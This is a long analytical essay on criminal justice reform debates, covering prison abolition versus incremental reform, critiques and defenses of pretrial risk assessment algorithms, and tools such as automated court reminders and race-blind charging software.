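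Butler returned to the argument in November 2025, in an online symposium on *Impermissible Punishments*, a history of prisons by the Yale law professor Judith Resnik. The book ends by proposing an "anti-ruination principle," which Stinneford (2025) summarizes in *Is Punishment Permissible?* as the idea that the government may punish people but may not ruin them. Resnik would apply it to prison itself, writing that "if it cannot, it must end."

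In *The Reformist Trap*, Butler (2025) objects that a minimum standard makes everything above it acceptable. He expects courts to spend decades deciding how much isolation, or how long a sentence, counts as ruin. They would reject the claims of prisoners whose suffering fell just short, and so certify their treatment as lawful. "The right creates its own ceiling," he writes. He draws his evidence from Resnik's own chapters on earlier minimum standards for prisons, and argues that those standards made imprisonment easier to justify. Butler wants prison abolition, the long-term aim of replacing prisons and policing with other ways of preventing and answering harm.

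Resnik gives two reasons for not calling for an end to prison. It would be very hard to win political support for ending it, and some form of confinement "marks the radical injuries caused by an individual." Butler calls the second reason plain retribution and says Resnik's own account of prison history shows that prisons have rarely served that purpose.

In *The Problems Punishment Produces*, Resnik (2025) answers that Butler misread her book. She says she described at length how violence continued in Arkansas prisons after courts intervened, and how judges apply a "prison discount" that excuses departures from the rights they announce. She also intends the principle for everyone who makes decisions about punishment, including people outside the courts. Her strongest point is that Butler leaves out prisoners such as Winston Talley and Martin Sostre, who asked for rights themselves at great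 personal risk. She adds that he wants housing, health care and jobs to make prisons unnecessary but has no plan for getting them. Butler had anticipated a similar complaint in 2013, when he wrote that it is useful to show that holy water does not cure cancer, even if you have no cure.

Resnik's history partly supports each of them. In the 1960s and 1970s the Supreme Court banned segregated prisons and required at least some health care where there had been none, a real gain for prisoners. In the 1980s it allowed prisons to put two people in a cell built for one, which helped states hold many more people. That ruling fits Butler's prediction, because it set a constitutional standard that gave overcrowding legal cover. But a Court with no interest in prisoners' rights might have allowed the crowding anyway.

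### Can the argument be tested?

The slogan "the system is working" is close to unfalsifiable. If harsh results show the system's purpose and mild results merely protect its reputation, no result could count against the claim. *The False Promise of Criminal Justice Reform*, a review in The Nation, reports a version that runs this risk. In the book under review, *Carceral Con*, Kay Whitlock and Nancy Heitzeg describe bipartisan reform as a deliberate effort to contain demands for abolition. Butler's claim about legitimation is more modest and doesn't require reformers to act in bad faith.

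Parts of Butler's argument can be tested. Surveys could show whether people think better of the courts after a reform, and records of protests and proposed laws could show whether campaigns then shrank. It is much harder to show that campaigners would have won more without the reform. A researcher would have to compare similar places, such as cities that the Justice Department investigated and cities with similar complaints that it did not. It would support Butler if the investigated cities saw campaigns fade faster and jail populations fall more slowly. His argument also requires a campaign that had a real chance of winning something larger, and he does not name one for *Gideon*.

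Mayeux writes in *What Gideon Did* that constitutional theorists see *Gideon* as imposing an existing national consensus on a few outlier states. If they are right, one could check whether resistance to prison growth was weaker in those states than in the rest. The test would miss any effect *Gideon* had as a national symbol, because that effect would have reached every state at once.

Recent history does not fit a strong version of the claim. The Justice Department was unusually active in police reform from 2009 to 2016, yet the protests of 2020 were among the largest in American history, according to *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, by the law professor Amna Akbar. Butler called the Ferguson report "one of the defining cultural artifacts of our time," and Inquest, an online magazine, argues that such reports can matter far more outside the city concerned than within it. The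 killing of George Floyd set off the 2020 protests, so they don't show that federal reform mobilized anyone, but they do suggest that it had not left people satisfied. When cities then began to restore the police budgets they had cut, The Nation attributed this to an apparent rise in crime, which has little to do with legitimation.

Butler thinks procedural rights are especially likely to impede change, because a fair process makes an unjust result look deserved. A right to a minimum wage might also make inequality look more acceptable, but it puts money in people's pockets. He does not say that every reform impedes change, and he supports decriminalizing drugs and urges people to keep becoming defense lawyers.

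In The Intercept's *The Criminal Justice System Is Not Broken* (2019), Alec Karakatsanis, a civil rights lawyer who also denies that the system is broken, judges a reform by whether it takes resources away from police and prisons and whether winning it makes the next fight easier. He calls his own group's bail lawsuit in Houston incremental, though by his account it got 12,000 people out of jail. He would oppose money for body cameras or for the offices of progressive prosecutors. Risk assessment tools change procedure and need court staff to run them, so they are among the reforms most open to this kind of objection.

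## How does the critique apply to risk assessment tools?

Murakawa and Butler developed their arguments about sentencing grids, police oversight and the right to a lawyer. Ben Green applied them to risk scores in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*. He disputes the promise of less biased decisions, arguing that a score does not remove discretion. Much of it moves to the people who define risk, produce the input data and set the thresholds, whom the defendant may never meet. The rest stays with the judge, who decides how to respond to the score.

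### Where the discretion goes

Defining risk means choosing which event to predict, such as any new arrest or only an arrest that leads to charges in court. A dispute in San Francisco suggests how much this choice can matter. SF Pretrial, the contractor that supervises people released before trial, had a "safety rate" of 94 percent for 2025, meaning that 94 percent of its clients were not arraigned on a new charge or for violating probation or parole. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) counts arrests instead, and finds that only 69.5 percent of 7,946 cases had none. The court's figure is preliminary. The court did not know when each client's supervision ended, so it assumed that supervision lasted until the case closed, which probably adds some arrests. The court also wanted to move the contractor's work to the probation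 department. Still, part of the gap comes from the definition, because many arrests never lead to an arraignment.

Green objects even more to what the usual definition leaves out. Someone in jail can't be arrested on the street, so if the chance of arrest is the only measure, release always looks worse than detention. The score leaves out the guilty pleas, illness and sexual abuse associated with jail, and the later crime that detention seems to cause, which Green says cancels out the crime it prevents in the short run. A judge can weigh these harms, but the tool gives a number only for the risk of release.

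Staff have more discretion over the input data when a tool depends on an interview. COMPAS interviewers ask, for example, whether there is much crime in the person's neighborhood. In 2016 a New York prisoner lost a bid for parole after a rehabilitation coordinator answered "yes" to a question about "notable disciplinary issues," although the man had gone a decade without an infraction. Other staff have chosen answers to produce the score they thought a person deserved. One study that Green cites found that they played down risk factors for minority defendants charged with minor offenses and read the facts more harshly for people charged with sexual or violent offenses.

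The PSA avoids interviews, but police still supply one of its inputs, the current charge. Lum, Boudin and Price examined San Francisco's 2016 and 2017 pilot of the PSA in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (2020). Boudin worked for the city's public defender, which provided the assessments. The researchers matched 1,916 of them to court records. For the cases that had ended, they recalculated each recommendation using only the charges that led to a conviction. In 27 percent of these cases, the original recommendation was stricter than the recalculated one.

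Suppose San Francisco police book a man for robbery after a scuffle over shoplifting, and he later pleads guilty to theft. Robbery was on the city's list of charges that automatically produced "Release Not Recommended," whatever the person's scores. If he had been booked for theft and had a clean record, he would probably have been released with court reminders. The charge affects the recommendation mainly through the local decision framework, so most of the discretion lay with the officer who chose the charge and the officials who wrote the list.

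The effect on final recommendations was almost the same for Black defendants (27.2 percent) and everyone else (27.5 percent), even though Black defendants were more often subject to an automatic exclusion based on a charge that did not stand up. More of them already had recommendations at or near the strictest level, which could rise little or no further. The 27 percent is also an imperfect measure of unfair charging. Some people whose charges fail did commit the crime, while others plead guilty to an inflated charge because they are stuck in jail. Waiting for prosecutors to review a booking would delay the release of low-risk people, because that review takes about 48 hours and staff complete the PSA within 24.

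Setting thresholds means deciding how much risk justifies a label or a restriction. No statistical method can decide this, because it depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with a week in jail. According to Green, the "high risk" label on some tools covers groups with a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 percent, and officials often don't know what probability a label stands for. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyzes early data from a trial of the PSA, makes the value judgment explicit. It concludes that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a jurisdiction gives enough weight to avoiding missed hearings and new arrests.

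Officials can also move a threshold after a tool is in use. The Department of Homeland Security adopted a risk tool for immigration detention in 2012, and Koulish and Evans (2022) report in *Punishing with Impunity* that its purpose was to curb detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that on June 5, 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. The people being assessed had not become more dangerous. The agency said it made the change to align its processes with an executive order, according to Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant 'Risk-Assessment System' to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018).

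Judges still decide how to respond to the score. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, departed from the tool's recommendation 85 percent of the time and released far fewer people than it advised. Judges using one juvenile tool often overrode recommendations to release but rarely those to detain, and detention rose. Race can also affect the response. In two experiments that Green cites, a score that suggested raising an estimate of risk influenced people more when the defendant was Black.

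All this is good evidence against calling the tools objective, but weaker evidence against using them, because a judge without a score has at least as much discretion and leaves less of a record. Lum and her colleagues could measure the effect of inflated charges only because San Francisco had written down its rules. Green accepts that reliance on subjective judgment is not a decisive objection, since any reform will depend on some of it. His case therefore depends on which way people use their discretion.

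### Why Green expects the tools to fail as reform

Green borrows his next argument from the "critique of rights," in which legal scholars such as Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet questioned whether winning new rights changes society much. He thinks risk tools share three weaknesses with rights.

Risk assessment tools are indeterminate, meaning that adopting one does not guarantee any particular result. The same formula can lead to release or detention, depending on who sets the thresholds and who reads the scores. Green expects the results to favor detention, because most political incentives in criminal justice do. But if results depend on local circumstances, a court that wants to release more people might find a score useful. Green allows for this but thinks such circumstances are rare, and most of his examples are failures.

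The tools also describe risk as something about the individual, so the natural response is to do something to that person, when better housing or health care might lower risk for a whole neighborhood. A score can miss changes in a person's circumstances. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, more of them will show up, but a tool built on older data will keep overestimating how many will not. Critics call these "zombie predictions." Green thinks the tools also treat racism as an individual problem, a fault in the judge that a formula can correct. Like the sentencing guidelines Murakawa described, even a perfectly accurate score would turn earlier discrimination into higher numbers for Black defendants.

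Finally, Green argues that the tools legitimize practices people might otherwise question by making them seem scientific. His main example is detaining defendants because they might commit crimes, which the Supreme Court upheld only in 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*. Reformers now present the practice as modern and evidence-based. One judge interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a sentencing tool, worried about the tool's racial bias but still thought judges needed to use it: "I'm a believer in science." This reaction fits Green's claim, but the interview doesn't show how common it is, and many of the other judges were skeptical.

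### Reformist reforms and the greedy algorithm

Data scientists often reply to such criticism that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) objects that data science has no agreed idea of what is good and no theory of how small improvements lead to larger ones. The essay, which he later revised, also appears in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

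Green draws on the social philosopher André Gorz, who distinguishes reformist from non-reformist reforms. A reformist reform "subordinates its objectives to the criteria of rationality and practicability" of the existing system. A non-reformist reform starts from "what should be made possible in terms of human needs and demands." Both are partial changes, and the distinction doesn't depend on their size. A county that wants to reduce its jail population could ask which defendants its judges would be comfortable releasing, and buy a tool to find them. Or it could ask what people accused of minor crimes need to keep their jobs and homes, and stop jailing them before trial. The second approach might release fewer people in its first year, but it would establish that a whole class of defendants does not belong in jail before trial.

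Green compares the reformist approach to a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate step at every stage without looking further ahead. Suppose a cashier owes a customer 30 cents and has quarters, dimes and pennies but no nickels. If she always hands over the largest coin that fits, she gives a quarter and five pennies, when three dimes would have used fewer coins. In harder problems, a greedy algorithm can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse although a much better solution exists further away. Green thinks reformers who look only for small improvements to the present system will get stuck in this way.

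The comparison holds where a small step is hard to undo or uses up resources that a larger step would need. San Francisco may be an example. During its reforms, the pretrial supervision agency grew from 30 staff and a $2.5 million budget to about 100 staff and $12 million, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing* (2026). An agency of that size has reasons to defend supervision against people who would rather see defendants released without it. But the risk tool was only one of several causes of the growth, and court rulings against unaffordable bail also pushed judges toward supervised release.

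The comparison with a greedy algorithm fails when a small reform leaves a larger one possible. The cashier could take back the quarter, and a legislature can repeal a risk tool or go beyond it. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023, after judges in Cook County had been using scores for years, and its law still lets judges consult a tool when they set release conditions. Something other than the tool may have made abolition possible, but the tool did not prevent it. A greedy algorithm stops because its rule forbids any step that makes things worse, but the better solution is no harder to reach than before. Green's claim about legitimation is that the small step does make the better solution harder to reach. That is a political claim, and the mathematics of greedy algorithms does not support it.

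The algorithm also needs an agreed measure of what is better, and by Green's own account, reformers don't have one. He argues that a risk tool and an end to pretrial detention express different ideals, even though both respond to the injustice of money bail. Supporters of the tool accept that courts should detain some defendants and want to improve how they are chosen, while people who want to end detention reject the practice. If so, the two groups disagree about what counts as better, and neither has missed an improvement that the other found.

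This explains why a more accurate score won't persuade an abolitionist. But supporting a tool doesn't commit anyone to the ideal behind it. Someone could want to end pretrial detention and still support a score that frees some people this year. The alternative also has less public support than Green suggests. He cites a 2018 poll in which 71 percent of New York voters favored ending pretrial jail for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and a national poll in which 46 percent favored ending cash bail and 24 percent opposed it. But neither proposal would end detention for people accused of violent crimes, the hardest part of what he wants.

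### Eaglin's objection to both sides

In *Racializing Algorithms* (2023), Jessica Eaglin, a law professor at Indiana University, criticizes both the scholars who would regulate or redesign the tools and those who would abolish them. She argues that both groups ask what algorithms do to Black people but treat race as a fact that exists before the law does anything. Drawing on critical race theory, Eaglin holds that law helps to create racial categories and to make the ranking of them seem natural. She identifies three assumptions that have this effect in the debate over algorithms.

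The first is that human prejudice is too deep for humans to overcome. Eaglin's example is an article by the law professor Sandra Mayson, who accepts that any prediction made in an unequal society will reproduce inequality, but prefers algorithms because the alternative is a judge's biased guess. Eaglin replies that this makes racism look like a force of nature that only a machine can resist, even though the machine is also a human practice. Mayson could fairly answer that someone can think judges are biased now, and want a check on them, without thinking they always will be.

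Eaglin also disputes that algorithms are a cheap and morally safe response to racism. The data are cheap because the federal government has spent decades paying states to build and automate criminal records. Algorithms also harm how people think about reform, since "rehabilitation" comes to mean managing a person's risk score. Finally, Eaglin disputes the assumption that race is fixed. Some scholars want to keep race out of the formulas because nobody can change their race, and others want to include it to make the results fairer. Eaglin thinks both treat race as a settled fact about a person, and that the second approach would also give tool designers the power to decide who belongs to which race.

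Abolishing algorithms would leave all these assumptions in place. A judge deciding without a score could still see Black defendants as naturally more dangerous. Eaglin therefore asks legal scholars to change the purpose of their articles. Those who favor abolition should describe other reforms, check that these don't rest on the same assumptions, and explain how racism keeps people from adopting them. Those who favor regulation should do the same for other ways of using or governing the tools. She applies this to her own earlier article, which proposed legal controls on how developers build sentencing tools. She would still propose them, but would now end by naming the racial beliefs that prevent their adoption.

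Eaglin admits that readers who want a legal fix may be disappointed. She also admits that calls for abolition may look utopian and lose their audience, and that detailed proposals for regulation may make algorithms seem more acceptable. Her program would change legal scholarship well before it changed what happens at a bail hearing. Her claims about the assumptions are also hard to disprove, although surveys could test part of the argument. If she is right, people who think prejudice is incurable should be more in favor of algorithms than other people are, and less in favor of spending the money on what she calls "institutions of care."

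### The claims that critics run together

Critics of risk tools argue, often in the same paragraph, that the tools do little, that they do harm, and that they crowd out better reforms. Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving one can weaken another. If judges ignore the scores, for example, the scores can't be sending many more people to jail.

To show that the tools do little, a researcher has to know what judges would have done without them. The Cook County figure doesn't show this, because a judge who departs from a recommendation 85 percent of the time may still be releasing more people than before. The best test is to randomly choose the cases in which judges see the score. In the trial of the PSA, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* found little overall effect on judges' decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. The score seemed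 to make judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky, so the small average effect may combine effects in opposite directions. The data were preliminary, and other courts may respond differently. A full test would also count days in jail, because defendants can remain there after a judge orders release if they can't meet the conditions.

To establish harm, the same comparison would have to show a worse result for defendants, such as more detention, a wider racial gap or more supervision. Much of the evidence so far identifies ways that harm could happen. The judges and officials in *Ghosting the Machine* worried that the sentencing tool would prompt courts to order background reports on low-risk defendants. A report can take 60 days or more, which some defendants would spend in jail. The danger is plausible, but most of the people predicting it weren't using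 the tool. Lum and colleagues measured stricter recommendations but had no data on what judges did with them. Supervision is even harder to judge. San Francisco's larger agency did harm if it supervised people who would otherwise have gone home without conditions, which is net-widening, but it did good if they would otherwise have stayed in jail. The number of staff doesn't show which happened.

Testing whether risk tools crowd out larger reforms would require evidence about political decisions. A researcher could compare similar states or counties with and without a risk tool to see which went on to limit detention or spend more on housing and treatment. But places interested in reform are more likely to adopt both the tool and the larger change, which would make the tool look helpful even if it had slowed reform. Records of debates would help if they showed legislators voting against a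 stronger bill because a risk tool was already in place. Green and Eaglin give reasons to expect crowding out, but they don't compare places in this way.

Reformers' actions offer evidence both for and against the critique. In 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups called for ending money bail without using risk tools. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the tools for years, declared that they could "no longer be a part of our solution." The tools had evidently not satisfied or quieted these groups. But the institute might have put those years of effort into something else.

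Crowding out is also the only one of the three claims that could justify opposing a tool that works. Dropping a score that does little or does harm doesn't hurt defendants. But opposing a score that gets people out of jail, for the sake of a larger reform, means that some people stay in jail who would otherwise be released. Critics who take that position need to show that the larger reform is likely enough to justify the wait.

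## How do data scientists defend incremental improvement?

Defenders of risk tools compare them with the decisions judges make unaided. In a bail hearing, a judge often has only a few minutes to guess whether a stranger will return to court. In *Even Imperfect Algorithms Can Improve the Criminal Justice System*, a *New York Times* commentary, Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón (2017) pointed out that the strictest judges in New York City were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. They acknowledged that algorithms can be biased. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, although both groups use the drug at similar rates, so a tool that predicts drug arrests will overstate the risk of Black defendants. The three researchers proposed predicting arrests for violence instead, which seem less skewed.

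Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, responded to the Pretrial Justice Institute's decision to abandon the tools. The benchmark, they write, "is not perfection but rather improving upon unaided human judgment." Bail laws require judges to consider risk, so if a court drops its tool, its judges must still estimate risk without it. They add that bias is much easier to correct in a formula than in a judge.

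### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that a formula could beat judges is a 2018 study of New York City bail decisions by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe it in a review of research on judges and algorithms. New York judges were supposed to consider mainly whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers had a definite outcome to check. They trained a model on court records, including charges and criminal history, and asked whether it would have chosen better than the judges.

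Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. The researchers got around part of this problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases, and their defendants are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest and count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 people, the same number as the strict judge released. If 10 of the algorithm's 80 missed court and 14 of the strict judge's did, the algorithm chose better.

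Strict judges in New York detained extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest people. Judges in general also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. In the simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could have fallen as well.

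The second figure matters more for decarceration, but it is harder to trust. To estimate a large cut in jailing, researchers have to guess how people whom even the most lenient judges detained would have behaved if released. A judge may have known something that the records left out. Kleinberg's team simulated several assumptions about how much such hidden information mattered, but no data can show which is right.

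In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2026), Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth show how much can depend on these assumptions. They used New York bail data to ask what would happen if the strictest 90 percent of judges had to release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent. They could infer nothing from random assignment alone about how the newly released people would behave, since the strict judges might free only people whom no judge would have released before. They could narrow the answer only by assuming that judges do not disagree too often, and they took the disagreement rate from panels of judges in São Paulo.

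### Judges who beat the algorithm

Later work supports the claim that judges make many bad predictions, but not the conclusion that a formula should always replace them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using a formula where judges made those mistakes improved the results, but the effect of using it everywhere was ambiguous because it depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

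The most detailed comparison of judges with an algorithm is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025). It studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and often overrode it. For each judge, it estimates how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, and nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

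The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain people because they had an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The skilled judges had similar politics and experience to the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement, so a court could not easily have picked them out in advance.

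Laboratory studies suggest one reason why judges predict badly. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had matched an algorithm, and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, in which participants were told immediately whether each guess was right. People predict much less well without such feedback. Judges rarely get it, and they can never learn whether someone they detained would have returned to court.

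The strength of the defense also depends on the tool, because the average judge may do worse than a good algorithm but better than the one the court uses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one American agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that had used advanced machine learning of the kind in the New York study. Most courts use simple checklists like the PSA, which predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. When a defendant who was later rearrested is compared with one who was not, the common pretrial tools give the first a higher score about 64 to 73 percent of the time. A 2025 analysis of the randomized trial of the PSA found that its bail recommendations had more errors than the decisions of judges working alone, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often.

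Critics also raise an objection that better data would not resolve. Courts can use more accurate predictions to reduce crime or to reduce jailing, and the New York simulations estimate the size of each reduction. The algorithm does not determine which goal a court should choose, and Ben Green argues that officials under political pressure will tend to choose detention.

### Other reforms as the benchmark

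Green accepts that judges are flawed but thinks the status quo is too easy a comparison. He argues that defenders should also compare data tools with every other available reform. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* makes the kind of argument he objects to when it claims that critics who reject the tools outright are in effect asking courts to give up on reform and leave bail as it is. That follows only if there are no other reforms. A county could also stop detaining people for misdemeanors, pay for defense lawyers at the first hearing, or help people get to court, and compare the effects of each on jail and crime.

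The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Updated Position on Risk Assessments* reports that when the institute was promoting risk tools, some places released many more people and many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute now credits the successful reforms to officials' commitment to decarceration. Many data scientists share these doubts. In 2019 researchers in statistics, machine learning, law and sociology sent an Illinois court commission a letter titled *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*.

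Desmarais and colleagues reply that they want most of what their critics want. They support a presumption of release, an end to money bail, better legal representation and more help for defendants, and see risk tools as one part of that package. Until the law changes, they say, judges will go on weighing criminal records and missed hearings, so they might as well weigh them with a tested and published formula. They also credit research on the tools with showing that most released people succeed and that typically only 1 to 3 percent are rearrested for a violent crime before trial, findings that defense lawyers can use.

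This is a reasonable answer where the law is not about to change, but it is less convincing as a case for the score itself. A court could publish the same success rates without scoring anyone, and if a tool works only as part of a package, someone has to show what it adds to the rest. Desmarais and colleagues cite studies in which courts that used tools detained fewer people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a pooled analysis of 22 such studies found small reductions in incarceration, but that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

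### The people in jail now

The saying that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good has moral force in criminal justice, because the people harmed by a delay are not the ones who choose it. An academic or campaigner who holds out for the end of pretrial detention can wait ten years, but someone in jail tonight because they cannot post $2,500 may lose a job within days. There is a strong case for a reform that would get that person out this month, even if it leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

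The word "good" is still vague, as Green complains. People have used the label "social good" both for software that helps hold police accountable and for a model that classified gang crimes in Los Angeles using police data he describes as notoriously biased. Many residents of the neighborhoods concerned would call the second project harmful. The vagueness objection has less force against the bail argument, where the good is fairly definite, since few of Green's allies would dispute that it is better for a person who poses no danger to be at home.

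A harder question is how much a small reform reduces the chance of a large one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a county holds 500 people before trial, and a risk score would free 50 of them. A proposed law against jailing people for misdemeanors would free 200, including those 50. If the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, it would free 60 people on average. With the score in place, the county frees 50 people for certain and another 150 if the law passes. Adopting the score would therefore free fewer people on average only if it cut the law's chance of passing from 30 percent to below about 7 percent.

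The result changes if the law is already likely to pass. If its chance starts at 60 percent, a fall to 46 percent would be enough to outweigh the score's benefit. If judges ignore the score and it frees nobody, any fall is a loss. The moral argument is therefore strong when the tool works and the larger reform is unlikely, and weak otherwise. It also applies to every reform that works quickly. Someone in jail tonight has no reason to prefer a score to a rule that frees everyone charged with a misdemeanor, if the county could adopt the rule just as fast.

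### *Gradual*

Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox defend small steps on political grounds in *Gradual: The Case for Incremental Change in a Radical Age* (2023). Both spent decades on criminal justice reform, mostly in New York City. Fox runs the agency behind the city's pretrial assessment, so he has an interest in the kind of reform he defends. They argue that sweeping proposals rarely pass and usually fail when they do. According to Kirkus Reviews, they also prefer small changes because officials can check whether a modest policy is working and correct it.

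Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox's main example is their own city, New York. Homicides there fell by 82 percent between 1990 and 2009 and car thefts by 93 percent, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Case for Incremental Change with Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox*. The city's jail population also shrank, and in The National Book Review's *Why Incremental Change May Be the Best Way to Make Things Better*, Berman and Fox credit incremental reforms for that decline. They write in their book that "over time, incremental reforms can add up to something truly transformative."

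In an earlier blog post, *How to Change the Criminal Justice System*, Berman gave another reason for going slowly. Laws and lawsuits can limit what police officers, judges and guards do, but he thinks lasting change needs some of their support, and that they are most likely to give it if they helped design the reform. In Cook County, for example, the tool gave judges new information but didn't change what they were willing to do, and they usually overrode it.

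New York is a less clear example than it looks. Crime also fell in most other large American cities in the 1990s, and many of them had not made New York's reforms. New York's approach in those years also included the stop-and-frisk policing that a federal judge found unconstitutional in 2013. Small reforms can also increase imprisonment. Naomi Murakawa argues that liberals helped to build American prisons through decades of procedural reforms. Small reforms may not accumulate, either. The law professor Megan Stevenson reviewed decades of randomized trials in criminal justice and concluded that few of the programs tested had lasting effects.

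Berman's own writing suggests that gradualists need radicals. In *Adapting to Change* (2019), he recalled learning in the 1990s to expect only isolated, incremental reform. Ideas that would have been "non-starters less than a decade ago," including closing the Rikers Island jails and ending cash bail, then became popular. He credited this partly to Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow* and Ta-Nehisi Coates's essays, neither of which argues for modest change. He also predicted that only a sustained rise in crime could reverse the mood. When crime appeared to rise after 2020, cities restored police budgets they had cut, roughly as he had predicted. On this evidence, ambitious demands can widen the range of reforms officials will consider, and careful implementation may help those reforms survive a backlash.

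### Slobogin's minimalism

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants a much smaller criminal justice system than most gradualists do. Minimalists such as Slobogin would keep criminal law, police and prisons but use them as little as possible. Slobogin would use risk tools to find the relatively few people who need to be confined, and deal with everyone else outside prison. In *The Minimalist Alternative to Abolitionism*, Slobogin (2024) argues that this could "radically reduce reliance on both prisons and police" without giving up the ability to prevent crime.

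Slobogin was answering *The Dangerous Few* (2022), Thomas Frampton's *Harvard Law Review* essay on the question abolitionists hear most often, which is what they would do with people who are likely to hurt others. Frampton argues that abolitionists should keep their position even for this group and challenge the assumptions behind the question. Slobogin rejects each of Frampton's reasons and adds that minimalism would also do more for the many people in prison who are not dangerous.

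Minimalism meets part of Murakawa's complaint, since it starts from the question of how many people the state should confine. It also has support on the left. Jacobin's *The Case for Carceral Minimalism* (2026) says that abolition's moment seems to have passed and that minimalism can provide the alternative socialists need. But the law professor Benjamin Levin asks what distinguishes minimalism from existing approaches to reform. Almost everyone wants only necessary punishment, but people disagree about how much is necessary, and the word "minimal" does not specify an amount.

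A risk tool does not give one either, and its errors matter more when the score decides who stays locked up. In New Jersey, about 20 percent of released defendants with the PSA's violence flag faced a new violent charge. Detaining all of them as the dangerous few would have jailed about four people who would not have faced such a charge for each one who would. Slobogin could reply that today's system makes the same mistake with many more people, without recording how often. That is a good reply as long as the threshold for detention stays high, but a tool can't keep it high. Nothing in the risk tool used by immigration officials stopped them from removing "release" from its recommendations in 2017.

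### Reform and overworked staff

The most recent version of the defense is about carrying out reforms and has little to do with predicting crime. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (2026), Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York Police Department who now teaches at New York University, observes that many of New York City's reforms have stalled. A federal monitor still finds problems with police stops, a program to divert emergency calls misses many eligible ones, and the city looks certain to miss next year's legal deadline for closing Rikers. He thinks part of the trouble is that reforms impose "information burdens" by requiring busy officials to look at each case more closely and consider alternatives to the usual response. The city can't afford to hire enough people to do that, so he turns to technology.

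*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) tests the kind of improvement he has in mind. The researchers worked with the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, and randomly assigned 5,709 clients to receive either automatic text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date, or no messages. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1 percent of clients who got no messages and 9.7 percent of those who did. Judges later jailed 6.2 percent of the first group and 4.8 percent of the second over a missed date.

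Text reminders cost about 60 cents per person for each case, or roughly $43 for each jailing avoided, not counting the cost of writing the software. The true figure could be several times higher, because the drop in jailing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Earlier trials had mixed results, and one that measured jail bookings found no significant effect. Reminders also can't help someone who has no childcare or no way to get to the courthouse.

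Court reminders are an incremental reform by data scientists that most critics of risk scores can accept. They don't label anyone, and the Pretrial Justice Institute's program includes help with court appointments. Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the 2017 defense of algorithms, also worked on the reminder study. Green's test still applies, because the trial compared messages with no messages, not with other reforms a county could make, such as telling judges to stop jailing people for a first missed court date.

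Chohlas-Wood's other large project is closer to the reforms Murakawa criticizes. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing a suspect's race, so names, skin color and mentions of race have to be removed from each police report, which would be slow by hand. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built bc2, a free program that does this with a language model, and describe it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). The model has to distinguish "Will" the suspect from "will" the verb, and a black car from a Black driver. Half of California's 58 counties reported using the program, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

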